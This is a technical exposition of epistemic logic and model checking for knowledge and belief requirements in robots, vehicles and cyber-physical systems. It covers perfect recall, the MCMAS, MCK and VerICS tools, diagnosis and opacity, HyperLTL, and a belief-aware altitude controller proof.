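The clock helps only at the beginning, when the number of steps limits how far the robot can have travelled, whereas perfect recall helps at any time. If 4 is the first reading of at least 3, the previous reading was at most 2, so the previous position was at most 3. The robot has moved by at most 1 since then, so it cannot be at 5.

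This argument depends on the robot knowing that only one step has passed. The manual also defines an asynchronous form of perfect recall, in which the agent has no clock and merges consecutive identical observations into one. Suppose the robot reads 2 at position 3, then 4 at position 4, then 4 again at position 5. Its record ends in "2, 4" at both position 4 and position 5, so when it first reads 4, it cannot rule out being at position 5.

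A real controller cannot store an ever-growing list of readings, but it may not need to. It can store the set $S$ of positions that are consistent with the readings so far, and update it after each new reading $r$:

$$S_{new} = \{p,\ p+1 : p \in S\} \cap \{r-1,\ r,\ r+1\}$$

With readings 0, 1, 2, 2 and 4, the set goes from {0} to {0, 1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and then {3, 4}, when the robot knows it is in the goal. *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (Gammie, 2025) used the theorem prover Isabelle to derive a program that builds such controllers, and proved it correct. For this robot, the program produced a finite automaton that acts on everything the robot could know with perfect recall. In larger systems, the number of possible sets can grow exponentially.

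Gammie's robot differs only in that its halt lasts for one step, so it must keep halting to stay put. Under the perfect-recall controller, once the robot knows it is in the goal, it halts at every later step. Under the controller with only a clock, the robot can halt at position 2 on a reading of 3 and then move again when the next reading is 2. The robot still cannot leave the goal, because every possible reading at position 4 is at least 3.

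A real controller is usually best modelled as a memoryless observer whose local state includes everything the controller stores, such as timers, flags and filtered estimates. If the robot stores only its reading, it can halt at position 2, read 1 at the next step, and no longer know that it is in the goal. Storing one extra bit to record the halt preserves that knowledge.

Perfect recall is more useful as an upper limit on what an agent can know. If an agent with perfect recall does not know a fact, no change to its software will let it know that fact while its sensors and the rest of the system stay the same. Perfect recall is also the cautious assumption for secrecy, since an onlooker may record everything they observe.

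### How the halting rule changes what the robot knows

The second column below lists the possible positions, given each reading, of a memoryless robot that never halts. The third lists them for a memoryless robot that follows the rule "halt at the first reading of at least 3".

| Reading | Never halts | Halts at 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
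| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | cannot occur |

Under the rule, the robot moves on from a position only after a reading of 2 or less, which means the position was at most 3, so the robot never gets beyond 4. The states that made a reading of 4 ambiguous are now unreachable, so even a memoryless robot knows it is in the goal whenever the reading is at least 3. The sensor and the robot's memory are the same in both columns.

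The rule also stops the robot as early as is safely possible. Only a reading of at least 3 excludes position 1, so no amount of memory would allow an earlier safe stop.

The program can also be written without numbers, as "halt when you know you are in the goal". Computer scientists call this a knowledge-based program. It is circular, because what the robot knows depends on which states are reachable, which depends on when it halts. For a memoryless robot, at least two concrete programs fit the description. One halts on any reading of 3 or more. The other halts only on a reading of exactly 3, and under that program the robot can read 2 at position 2 and then 4 at positions 3, 4 and 5. The robot therefore cannot conclude from a reading of 4 that it is in the goal, so the program correctly ignores that reading. According to the manual, this second program is sound but not complete. *Knowledge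 as a Tool in Motion Planning and Uncertainty* includes a natural example of such protocols "lacking a canonical implementation". Gammie's theory avoids the ambiguity by requiring that agents can always tell the time, which makes the implementation essentially unique.

What an agent knows also depends on the programs other agents run. In *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, Huang and van der Meyden (2016) place two robots on a track with positions 0 to 10. Robot A starts at 0 and moves right, and robot B starts at 10 and moves left. They must meet at position 2 or beyond without colliding, and neither can detect the other. Sensor errors are again at most 1. A halts on a reading of 3, 4 or 5, which leaves it at 2, 3 or 4. B halts on a reading of 4, 5 or 6. When B reads 7, it is at position 6 or beyond, so it knows that its next step is safe because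 A's program never takes A past 4.

Suppose an engineer changes A's threshold from 3 to 4. A still stops in a permitted place, but it may now stop at position 5. If B is at 6 and reads 7, it moves to 5 and hits A. B's program and sensor are unchanged, but its reading of 7 no longer guarantees a free position. The same could happen to a car whose knowledge depends on how other manufacturers' cars behave, if one of those manufacturers updates its software.

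The timing of the program's steps also affects the result. The manual includes a faulty version of the single robot's program that takes one extra step between leaving its waiting loop and halting. The robot reads 3 at position 4 and knows at that moment that it is in the goal, but it then halts at position 5.

### What happens if the model omits a sensor fault

In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) warn that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend "crucially, and in subtle ways" on assumptions about the system. In the logic, anything an agent knows is true, but this is guaranteed only for situations in the model.

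Suppose the real sensor is sometimes wrong by 2, but the verifier has modelled errors of at most 1. The model checker confirms that the robot knows it is in the goal whenever the reading is at least 3. The real robot can read 3 at position 1 and halt there, outside the goal. Omitting a fault removes possible states from the model, so the modelled robot knows more and an epistemic check becomes easier to pass. Omitting states can have the opposite effect on a secrecy requirement, because the onlooker may appear to know too much.

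If the verifier includes sensor errors of up to 2, the check fails, and no other program would succeed. The robot might read 3 at each of positions 2, 3 and 4. A robot that had stayed at position 1 could have received the same readings, so halting would be unsafe, and the robot passes through the goal without knowing it was there. Perfect recall does not help, so the designer needs a better sensor or a larger goal.

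For a maximum error of $e$, the goal needs $2e+1$ consecutive positions, which is three when the error is 1 and five when it is 2. LaValle's textbook on planning has a similar example in section 11.3.1, *Basic Nondeterministic Examples*, where readings can be wrong by up to 5. A plan can guarantee that the robot reaches a goal extending from −5 to 5, which is eleven positions, but no plan can guarantee that it reaches a goal consisting of position 0 alone.

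If the model includes every conceivable fault, any reading can occur at any position, and the sensor gives the robot no information. The verifier therefore has to exclude some faults and should list them with the result. Assigning probabilities to errors avoids the choice between fully including and fully excluding each fault, but the robot then has only a degree of belief about where it is.

### Logical omniscience

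One of the axioms that Lomuscio and Penczek list for knowledge is

$$K_i(\varphi \rightarrow \psi) \rightarrow (K_i\varphi \rightarrow K_i\psi)$$

If an agent knows $\varphi$ and knows that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, then it knows $\psi$. Agents also know every theorem of the logic, so they know every logical consequence of what they know. This is called logical omniscience, and no computer or person has it. Logical omniscience follows from the definition of $K$, because if $\varphi$ is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out, so is everything that follows from $\varphi$.

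The usual reply is that $K$ measures the information available to an agent. Fagin and colleagues call it an "external, information-based notion", and Huang and van der Meyden describe knowledge as "implicitly available" in an agent's local state. The robot's program only compares a number with 3. It doesn't represent the goal or reason about sensor errors, because the designer did that reasoning in advance.

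That answer works well for the robot, where the reasoning takes a few lines, but much less well where the reasoning is hard. Suppose an agent observes a number that is the product of two large primes. Only one pair of primes fits the observation, so under the definition the agent knows both, even if its software could never find them. Perfect recall can cause a similar problem, because working out what follows from a long history may take an impractical amount of computation.

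How much this matters depends on the requirement. If an onlooker must *not* know something, $K$ overestimates what the onlooker can infer, so the check is conservative and may raise false alarms. The same overestimate is dangerous when a car *must* know something, because the car may pass the check without its software ever deriving it.

A practical remedy is to connect $K$ to something in the program. The MCK manual checks the formula

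$$\Box(test \leftrightarrow K_{robot}\,goal)$$

where *test* is the program's own condition, "the reading is at least 3". From left to right, the formula requires that the robot's information supports its decision to halt. From right to left, it requires the program to use that information as soon as it is available. Robot A with the threshold of 4 would fail the second part: on a reading of 3 it already knows that it has reached position 2, and it keeps going.

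The same approach works for the earlier requirement that a car find out within two seconds whether the lane is clear. The car's program could have one flag for "clear" and another for "blocked", and the verifier could require it to set one of them in time and never to set the wrong one. By Moses's argument, if a flag is never wrong, the program sets it only when the car knows that the lane is in that state, so an ordinary temporal model checker can verify the whole requirement. The epistemic formula is still useful earlier in the design, when the engineer needs to know whether the sensors provide enough information for any program to set the flags correctly.

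## Checking knowledge requirements on finite models

A small table of readings was enough to decide by hand when the corridor robot knows it is in the goal. Larger models need a program, and the amount of computation depends mainly on how much the agents remember and on whether the formula refers to what one agent knows about another's knowledge.

### Time and knowledge in one formula

A verifier can add $K$ to a linear-time logic, such as LTL, or to a branching-time logic, in which each temporal operator also specifies whether it covers all possible futures or only some. $AG\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every point on every path from the current state, and $EF\,\varphi$ that at least one path leads to a state where $\varphi$ holds. Lomuscio and Penczek call the branching version with knowledge CTLK. It can express requirements that LTL cannot, such as

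$$AG\;EF\;K_{robot}\,goal$$

or, wherever the robot is, it could still come to know that it is in the goal. The formula is true of the robot that halts on a reading of 3 or more. It is false of a robot that never halts, because that robot can walk past position 4 and never return.

Both kinds of logic also have operators for groups of agents. Suppose two memoryless computers monitor a robot that never halts, each using its own sensor with an error of at most 1. The robot is at position 4, computer 1 reads 3, and computer 2 reads 5.

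- *Individual knowledge.* Computer 1 knows that the position is from 2 to 4, and computer 2 that it is from 4 to 6. Everybody therefore knows that it is at least 2, written $E_G$ for a group $G$.
- *Distributed knowledge*, $D_G$. By pooling their readings, the computers could work out that the position is exactly 4. Formally, the group confuses two states only if every member confuses them.
- *Common knowledge*, $C_G$. As far as computer 1 can tell, the robot might be at 2 and computer 2 might be reading 1. In that case computer 2 could not rule out position 0. Computer 1 therefore does not know that computer 2 knows that the position is at least 2. Longer chains of this kind reach every position in the corridor, so the computers have no common knowledge about where the robot is.

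### The labelling algorithm

A model checker for branching-time logic works from the innermost part of a formula outwards and labels each part with the set of reachable states where it is true. For a memoryless agent $i$, Lomuscio and Penczek handle $K_i\varphi$ in three steps:

1. Find the states where $\varphi$ fails.
2. Add every reachable state that agent $i$ cannot distinguish from one of them.
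3. Take the complement.

With $G$ now standing for the set of reachable states and $SAT(\varphi)$ for the states where $\varphi$ is true, this gives

$$SAT(K_i\varphi) = G \setminus \{g \in G : g \sim_i g' \text{ for some } g' \in SAT(\neg\varphi)\}$$

The robot that halts on a reading of 3 or more can be at positions 0 to 4, with three possible readings at each, so there are fifteen combinations. Whether it has halted affects neither the goal nor the reading, so the calculation can ignore it. The goal condition fails at positions 0 and 1, which gives six combinations, with readings from −1 to 2. Three other combinations share those readings: position 2 with a reading of 1 or 2, and position 3 with a reading of 2. Removing all nine leaves six, with readings of 3, 4 or 5. The robot therefore knows that it is in the goal exactly when its reading is at least 3. This is also its halting test,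 so $AG(test \leftrightarrow K_{robot}\,goal)$ holds.

Raimondi points out that $K$ behaves like the temporal operator $AX$, "in every next state", with indistinguishability in place of the program's steps. The group operators need only small changes. For distributed knowledge, the second step adds states that every member of the group confuses with the same bad state. For "everybody knows", it adds states that at least one member confuses with a bad state. For common knowledge, the model checker repeats the "everybody knows" step until it finds no new states.

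All of this can be done without listing the indistinguishable pairs. The model checker MCMAS stores a set of states as an ordered binary decision diagram, a compact graph of the Boolean function that is true for exactly those states. In their 2015 paper on the tool, Lomuscio and co-authors explain that MCMAS removes every variable outside the agent's local state from the diagram, then intersects the result with the reachable states. For the robot, removing the position from the six bad combinations leaves the readings −1 to 2, and intersecting with the reachable states gives the nine reachable combinations with those readings.

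When $K_i\varphi$ fails, MCMAS returns a state that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one and in which $\varphi$ is false. For example, if the sensor can be off by up to 2, the robot might be at position 2 in one state and position 1 in the other, with a reading of 3 in both. An engineer can compare the states to see which situations the sensor fails to distinguish.

Lomuscio and Penczek conclude that adding knowledge very often makes model checking no harder than it is for plain temporal logic. The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is the usual obstacle in model checking.

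### Perfect recall and sets of possible states

If an agent remembers its observations, the current state no longer determines what it knows. Two histories can end in the same state and leave the agent with different information. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, solves this for linear-time logic by tracking a *belief set* $B$, which contains every state consistent with the agent's observations so far. After a new observation $o$, the set becomes

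$$B' = \{q' : \text{some } q \in B \text{ has a step to } q' \text{ that the agent observes as } o\}$$

The belief set $B$ generalises the set of positions that the robot's perfect-recall controller stored. The agent knows $\varphi$ when $\varphi$ holds in every state in $B$. The model checker builds a larger model in which each state pairs a system state with a belief set. It can then treat $K\varphi$ as an ordinary label and finish with a temporal check. A model with $n$ states has $2^n$ possible belief sets, so handling the first $K$ may make the model exponentially larger.

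A set of system states cannot always represent an agent's uncertainty about the past. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, give an example in which two runs produce the same observations and end in the same state, but an event $p$ occurred in only one of them. The belief set contains only that state, so it cannot show that the agent is uncertain whether $p$ occurred. Their construction therefore tracks pairs of a system state and a record of the relevant past. In this example the set contains two pairs, one for each history.

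Nesting the knowledge of different agents repeats the exponential step. To evaluate $K_a K_b\,\varphi$, the model checker must consider both the states that $a$ thinks possible and the belief sets that $b$ might have in them. It first builds the larger model for $b$, then takes sets of that model's states for $a$. Starting from ten states, $b$ has up to 1,024 belief sets and the larger model has up to 10,240 states, so $a$ has up to $2^{10{,}240}$ belief sets, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Another change of agent would put that number in the exponent. The complexity is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it for every formula.

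These are worst cases, and the robot's belief sets never contain more than three positions, however long its corridor is. The requirements that take the most computation are those that switch agents, as in the convoy example, where car 2 must know that car 1 knows of the signal. Repeating the same agent takes much less, because an agent's observations determine what it knows, so $K_a K_a\,\varphi$ is equivalent to $K_a\,\varphi$.

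### Choosing between MCMAS, MCK and VerICS

Three model checkers support knowledge directly.

| | MCMAS | MCK | VerICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | memoryless | memoryless, with a clock, or with perfect recall | memoryless |
| Temporal logic | branching, plus operators for strategies | linear and branching | linear and branching, plus real time |
| Method | decision diagrams | decision diagrams, bounded and explicit-state checking | decision diagrams and SAT solvers |
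| Maintenance | latest public version is 1.3.0 | manual and web version are 1.1.0 | unclear |

MCK is the natural choice for perfect recall. Its home page, UNSW's *Model Checking Knowledge*, describes it as a testbed for different approaches and lists both synchronous and asynchronous perfect recall. Raimondi cautions that MCK supports perfect recall for only some patterns of formula. To make an agent remember something in MCMAS, an engineer has to add variables for it to the agent's local state.

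VerICS translates the problem into a propositional formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. In bounded checking, the solver searches for a counterexample of limited length. To refute $K_i\varphi$, it searches for one path to the current state and another from the start to a state where $\varphi$ is false but which looks the same to agent $i$. Each further knowledge or temporal operator in the requirement adds at least one more path.

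VerICS also handles continuous time, which Lomuscio and Penczek illustrate with a railway crossing. A train signals its approach, a controller orders the gate to close exactly 100 milliseconds later, and the gate closes within another 100. VerICS can verify that the train considers possible a state in which it has signalled and the gate will not close within 50 milliseconds. The example is close to a real cyber-physical system, but the train has information about the controller's and the gate's timers that a real train might lack. This is because the logic counts two states as indistinguishable only if the readings of *all* the clocks fall in the same zone, a class of readings that the method treats as equivalent.

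None of the three tools shows much sign of recent development. MCMAS's graphical interface requires Java 7, according to Imperial College London. MCK's manual dates from August 2014, and UNSW's web page *MCK* runs the same version. Imperial College London has also released experimental variants of MCMAS that handle systems with an unlimited number of agents or with agents that join and leave. It describes these variants in *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*.

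Puzzles dominate the published benchmarks. Lomuscio and Penczek report that by 2007 model checkers could handle the dining cryptographers problem with eight or more cryptographers and about $10^{36}$ states. In the muddy children puzzle, children see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own, and work out from each other's answers whether they are muddy. MCMAS checked that any muddy child who claims to know they are muddy does know it. The check took 13 to 17 minutes for 120 children, depending on how the tool ordered the variables in its decision diagrams.

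Another benchmark is a puzzle about a hundred prisoners who communicate through a single light switch. The largest published case has 25 prisoners and took from 1.7 to 2.4 hours. The test checks whether the prisoners can secure their release, using a formula that contains no $K$, so the result measures the tool's capacity and not the resources needed to check knowledge. Puzzles like these have many nearly identical agents with few variables each, and are a poor guide to performance on a vehicle with a few complicated components.

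Every variable in these tools has a finite range, so physical models need care. If a variable in MCMAS exceeds its upper bound, the tool truncates it to a permitted value, which could move a robot back along its corridor without warning. Lomuscio and co-authors provide an optional check for such overflows. MCMAS also supports fairness conditions, which are formulas that must be true infinitely often on every path the tool considers. The robot model needs one to exclude paths where the robot stays in one place forever.

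### When messages matter most

*Dynamic epistemic logic* is often a better choice if the main question is how messages change what agents know, because its formulas include acts of communication. In the simplest version, $[!\psi]\varphi$ means that if $\psi$ is true, $\varphi$ holds after a public announcement of $\psi$. The announcement removes every state where $\psi$ is false. A car whose sensor reads 6 does not know whether the lane is clear, but $[!clear]\,K_{car}\,clear$ holds because the announcement removes the states where the lane is blocked. Richer versions cover private messages, where some agents learn the content and others may notice only that someone sent a message.

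In *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) study the structures used by SMCDEL, a model checker for dynamic epistemic logic (DEL). Checking formulas with public announcements takes polynomial time on an explicit list of states. When binary decision diagrams represent the states, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is harder only relative to the size of its input, which can be exponentially smaller than the explicit list, and Behnke and colleagues recommend writing the compact description directly. The logic can represent changes in the world as well as in knowledge, but the verifier has to supply each change as an event, so it suits a short exchange of radio messages better than a long drive.

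### Diagnosis and opacity

Engineers had studied two kinds of knowledge requirement on finite models under other names. *Diagnosis* requires an observer to learn of a fault. *Opacity* requires an observer not to learn a secret. Both concern the past, so they use the operator $\Diamond^-\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ holds now or held earlier. Bollig and colleagues write them as

- diagnosis: $\Box(f \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,D]}\,K_a\,\Diamond^- f)$
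- opacity: $\Box\,\neg K_a\,\Diamond^- sec$

In the diagnosis formula, $f$ marks a fault that the observer $a$ cannot see directly, such as ice in an airspeed probe, and $D$ is the longest acceptable delay in steps. The formula holds exactly when it is possible to build an alarm that uses only $a$'s observations, never sounds falsely, and starts within $D$ steps of any fault and keeps sounding.

Bollig and colleagues compare three systems whose observer normally sees the same signal $p$ at every step:

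- If a fault leaves the signal unchanged, the observer never learns of it.
- If the signal drops out for the one step when the fault occurs, the observer knows at once. With perfect recall it still knows later, but a memoryless observer loses the knowledge when $p$ returns.
- If the fault eventually changes the signal to $r$, but only after an arbitrary number of normal steps, the observer is certain to learn of the fault, but no value of $D$ is large enough.

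The third system depends on a fairness condition that rules out waiting forever. Bollig notes that in a finite model without fairness conditions, if detection is certain to happen eventually, it happens within some fixed delay.

With several observers, it may be enough for at least one of them to detect the fault, but it is then harder to confirm that no fault has occurred. Suppose a fault makes exactly one of two sensors flicker, and each computer sees only its own sensor. The computer whose sensor flickers knows about the fault. If neither sensor has flickered, neither computer can rule out a flicker in the other's sensor, so neither knows that no fault has occurred. Bollig proves that a single observer that can detect every fault within $D$ steps can also confirm, with the same delay, that no fault has occurred.

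The opacity formula has a gap of its own, since it allows an onlooker to learn that the secret event did *not* happen. If a drone's operator wants to hide whether it visited a depot, the onlooker must be unable to know either answer:

$$\Box\,\neg(K_a\,\Diamond^- sec \,\vee\, K_a\,\neg\Diamond^- sec)$$

### Comparing traces directly

Hyperproperty logics can express many of the same requirements without $K$. The best known, HyperLTL, puts quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula. Let $same$ mean that the observer sees the same thing on traces $\pi$ and $\pi'$ at the current step. Opacity becomes

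$$\forall\pi\,\exists\pi'.\;\Box(same \wedge \neg sec_{\pi'})$$

The trace condition requires every trace to have a counterpart that looks the same and never contains the secret. The epistemic formula is slightly weaker because it allows a different counterpart at each moment, but the two conditions are equivalent on finite models without fairness conditions.

Diagnosis needs no existential quantifier. Bollig shows that it fails exactly when two traces give the same observations until $D$ steps after a fault on one of them, while the other is still free of faults. The requirement is that no such pair exists:

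$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'.\;\neg\big[(same \wedge \neg f_{\pi'})\;U\;(f_\pi \wedge \Box_{[0,D]}(same \wedge \neg f_{\pi'}))\big]$$

An engineer can run two copies of the model side by side and check the part of the formula after the quantifiers with an ordinary temporal model checker, such as Spin or NuSMV. This does not require belief sets, and Bollig accordingly finds that bounded diagnosis takes only polynomial time in the size of the model and the number of steps $D$.

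Opacity is PSPACE-complete. A counterexample is a trace for which *every* trace that looks the same contains the secret, so a single pair of traces cannot establish one. Tools such as AutoHyper and HyperQB handle HyperLTL formulas with such mixed quantifiers, while MCHyper works best when all the quantifiers are of one kind. HyperLTL cannot fully replace $K$, because it quantifies over traces once, at the front of the formula, whereas $K$ inside a temporal operator quantifies over a new set of traces at each moment. More expressive hyperproperty logics can express this. Bollig credits Finkbeiner and Siber with using a translation into such a logic to show that model checking is decidable for all of LTL with perfect-recall knowledge, and their work on explainability extends the same logic.

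### The cost without alternation between agents

Diagnosis and opacity requirements do not involve what one agent knows about another's knowledge, even when a diagnosis formula mentions several observers. In July 2026, Bollig and colleagues showed that checking formulas with this restriction is EXPSPACE-complete in a logic that combines perfect-recall knowledge, past operators and numerical time limits. In the worst case, checking therefore requires memory exponential in the size of the model and formula.

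| Logic with perfect recall | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|
| Future operators only, any nesting of agents | non-elementary |
| Future operators only, no alternation between agents | PSPACE-complete |
| Past operators and time limits, no alternation between agents | EXPSPACE-complete |

The jump from PSPACE to EXPSPACE comes from combining knowledge with the past, since the problem is already this hard with one agent, one $K$ and no time limits. The proof encodes a tiling puzzle on a grid $2^m$ columns wide. A trace lists the tiles row by row, so a tile and the one above it are $2^m$ cells apart, too far apart to count with a short formula. The model therefore contains two markers that the agent cannot see and that may be on any two tiles. A single $K$ at the end of the trace covers every possible placement. The formula uses past operators to find the markers and requires the colours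 to match whenever the markers are on vertical neighbours.

Time limits add little to the complexity of model checking, partly because of how Bollig and colleagues define them. In their logic, $\Diamond_{[2,5]}\varphi$ means that the *first* occurrence of $\varphi$ comes between 2 and 5 steps from now. Under the standard definition, where any occurrence in that window counts, model checking is EXPSPACE-complete even without knowledge operators. They conjecture that adding knowledge and past operators would then raise the complexity by another exponential.

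For a verifier, the result is mostly useful as an upper bound. One algorithm can check every requirement of this form with complexity far below the non-elementary bound, but some requirements, such as bounded diagnosis, are much easier to check. The result also depends on time passing in discrete steps. In dense time, where events can happen at any real-numbered moment, opacity is undecidable.

### When over-approximation is safe

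A finite model of a physical system is usually an over-approximation. Like an over-approximated set of reachable states, it is safe for checking a requirement such as "never collide". For a knowledge requirement, its safety depends on whether the agent must know something or must not know it.

Let $M$ be the real system and $M^+$ an over-approximation that contains every trace of $M$ with the same observations. Suppose the model checker finds that $K_a\varphi$ holds in $M^+$ at some moment on a real trace. Then $\varphi$ is true on every trace in $M^+$ that has looked the same to $a$ so far. These include all the matching traces in $M$, so $K_a\varphi$ holds in $M$ too. A successful check of $\Box(pass \rightarrow K_{car}\,clear)$ or of the diagnosis formula therefore carries over to the real system. A failed check may be a false alarm. For example, if the real sensor error is at most 1 but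 the model allows 2, the model checker can reject a robot that meets the requirement.

The fact $\varphi$ must remain true when traces disappear. "The lane is clear" and "the car will not collide on any path" remain true. "The car can still stop in time", which uses $EF$, may become false, because the path on which the car stops might exist only in $M^+$.

For secrecy, the argument is reversed. Suppose a car takes the river road only when it goes to the hospital, so an onlooker who sees it there knows its destination. An engineer's simplified model also allows airport trips along the river, which the real car never makes. In that model the onlooker cannot tell where the car is going, so the model checker wrongly confirms that the destination is secret.

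An over-approximation can still find leaks. If the onlooker learns the secret on a real trace despite the extra possibilities in $M^+$, it also learns the secret in $M$. To prove that there are no leaks, a verifier can use two models, one for each quantifier in the HyperLTL formula. It must show that every trace of an over-approximation has an innocent counterpart in an *under*-approximation, which contains only behaviours the real system can produce.

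Some requirements contain both cases. For $\Box(test \leftrightarrow K_{robot}\,goal)$, a successful check on an over-approximation is reliable for $test \rightarrow K_{robot}\,goal$ but not for the converse, $K_{robot}\,goal \rightarrow test$. Extra traces can only reduce what the modelled robot knows, so a program that halts too late may still pass the check of the converse.

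## Verifying knowledge and belief about continuous quantities

The corridor robot's position is a whole number, so a model checker can list the positions it might be in. A car's position is a real number, and a single sensor reading is compatible with uncountably many values, so the belief set that tracks the car's possible states is infinite and no program can enumerate it. Rounding the values to a finite grid makes the set finite, but changes both how the system moves and what observers can tell apart.

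Engineers know fairly well how to approximate continuous motion with a discrete model. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a workflow for LTL requirements, with public code and three case studies. The engineer divides the state space into cells and includes every transition between cells that the real system might make. For the requirement "never collide", a cell counts as a collision if any point in it is one. The guide warns against mistakes such as leaving out states or transitions and deleting behaviour that looks degenerate but that the real system can produce.

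An epistemic check also needs an accurate model of observation. Suppose an engineer divides a road into one-metre cells and models an observer who sees only which cell a car is in. Two cars 20 centimetres apart, on either side of a boundary, look different in the model, although a real radar may be unable to separate them. Two cars 90 centimetres apart in the same cell look identical, although the radar may separate them easily. The first error gives the observer too much information, so a check that the observer knows something may wrongly succeed. The second gives the observer too little, so a secrecy check may wrongly succeed.

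Dividing a continuous quantity into cells of indistinguishable values misrepresents an observer with limited precision, however small the cells are. An observer that cannot distinguish values differing by at most 1 cannot tell 0 from 0.8, or 0.8 from 1.6, but it can tell 0 from 1.6. Cells cannot reproduce this pattern, because if 0 shared a cell with 0.8, and 0.8 with 1.6, all three would be in the same cell. The observer also violates the familiar law that whoever knows something knows that they know it. When the value is 0, the observer knows that the value is at most 1. But it does not know that it knows this, because it cannot rule out 0.8, and at 0.8 it could not rule out values above 1.

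### Adding beliefs to differential dynamic logic

A proof can avoid the grid altogether. In differential dynamic logic, the logic behind the KeYmaera X prover, variables stand for real numbers, and one proof covers all their values. Its programs use these constructs:

- $x := \theta$ sets $x$ to the value of $\theta$, and $x := *$ sets it to an arbitrary real number.
- $x' = \theta \,\&\, \chi$ follows a differential equation for any length of time, as long as $\chi$ stays true.
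- $?\varphi$ continues only if $\varphi$ is true.
- $\alpha;\beta$ runs one program after the other, $\alpha \cup \beta$ runs either, and $\alpha^*$ repeats a program any number of times.

Besides $[\alpha]\varphi$, which covers every run of $\alpha$, the logic has $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ holds after at least one run. A typical safety theorem has the form

$$pre \rightarrow [(ctrl;\ plant)^*]\,safe$$

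where *ctrl* is the controller's decision and *plant* the physical motion. To prove it, a verifier finds an invariant that is true at the start, survives one round of the loop, and implies safety.

*Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) extends this logic so that a controller can act on what it believes. Agent $a$ has a perceived altitude $alt_a$, which is separate from the true altitude $alt$. $B_a(\xi)$ means that the agent believes $\xi$, and $P_a(\xi)$ means that it considers $\xi$ possible. The learning operator $L_a(\gamma)$ is a program that changes only beliefs.

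The semantics combines the real state with a set of possible worlds, each of which assigns values to the perceived variables. The agent believes $\xi$ if $\xi$ holds in every possible world. Beliefs can be false because perceived values need not match real ones: every world may have $alt_a > 1000$ while $alt$ is 800. Real variables have the same value in all the worlds, so $B_a(alt > 0)$ means the same as $alt > 0$, and the belief operator only makes a difference when the formula mentions a perceived variable.

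The semantics executes $L_a(\gamma)$ by running $\gamma$ in each possible world and collecting all the outcomes as the new possible worlds. Physical motion does not change these worlds. If an aircraft sinks and nobody looks at the altimeter, $alt$ falls but the pilot's beliefs stay the same.

Martins and colleagues add proof rules for each kind of learning. The simplest work as follows:

| The agent learns | What the rule does |
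|---|---|
| $x_a := \theta$ | substitutes $\theta$ for $x_a$ in the formula still to be proved |
| $x_a := *$ | discards earlier beliefs about $x_a$, but keeps what was possible |
| $?\xi$ | adds $B_a(\xi)$, and discards every assumption about what was possible |

The last rule discards possibilities because learning eliminates worlds. A pilot who thought the plane might be below 100 feet may rule that out after checking the altimeter. The project's poster, *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that the rules become unsound if they ignore this. However, the rule may also discard possibilities that learning did not eliminate.

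### The altitude controller

Martins and colleagues use the logic to prove that a simple controller keeps an aircraft above the ground. Perceived altitude exceeds true altitude by less than $\varepsilon$, decisions come at most $T$ apart, and the aircraft climbs or descends at speed 1. Each round of the loop has three parts:

- *Observe:* $L_a(alt_a := *;\ ?(alt_a - alt < \varepsilon))$
- *Decide:* if $B_a(alt_a - T - \varepsilon > 0)$, descend; if $P_a(alt_a - T - \varepsilon \le 0)$, climb
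- *Fly:* $t := 0;\ t' = 1,\ alt' = y_v \,\&\, t < T$, where $y_v$ is $-1$ or $1$

The arithmetic is easy for a single reading. Let $T = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 50$, and suppose the altimeter reads 70. The controller may descend because $70 - 10 - 50$ is positive. The true altitude is above 20, and the aircraft loses at most 10 before the next decision, so it stays above 10.

The general proof uses the invariant $alt > 0 \wedge T > 0$. Climbing obviously preserves it. For descent, the proof has four steps:

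1. After observing, the pilot believes that $alt > alt_a - \varepsilon$.
2. The test for descent adds the belief that $alt_a > T + \varepsilon$.
3. Together these give $B_a(alt > T)$. The formula no longer mentions perceived altitude, so $alt > T$ is true.
4. The aircraft descends for at most $T$ at speed 1, so it stays above the ground.

Steps 1 to 3 concern belief, and step 4 is ordinary reasoning about motion. The proof depends on the direction of the sensor error. An altimeter that reads too low only makes the controller cautious. One of the paper's introductory examples reverses the inequality, and that version would not support this proof.

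The observation program first discards the old perceived altitude and then accepts any new one that satisfies the error bound. The project's slides, *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic (d4L) for Belief-Aware Cyber Physical Systems*, omit the first step. Without it, old perceived altitudes would persist as the aircraft moved, and an observation could only eliminate some of them.

The safety proof is correct, but under the published definitions this controller never descends. The error bound limits how far $alt_a$ can be above $alt$ but not how far below, so after every observation, some possible world has a perceived altitude of minus one million. The pilot therefore never believes that perceived altitude exceeds $T + \varepsilon$, and always climbs. Martins and colleagues do not mention this, but they give a two-sided bound elsewhere in the paper, $(alt_a - alt)^2 \le \varepsilon^2$,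 which solves the problem. The table compares the two bounds with a single reading, again for $T = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 50$.

| Model of the altimeter | Perceived altitudes when $alt = 100$ | When the controller descends |
|---|---|---|
| one-sided bound | everything below 150 | never |
| two-sided bound | everything from 50 to 150 | true altitude above 110 |
| single reading | one value from 50 to 150 | reading above 60 |

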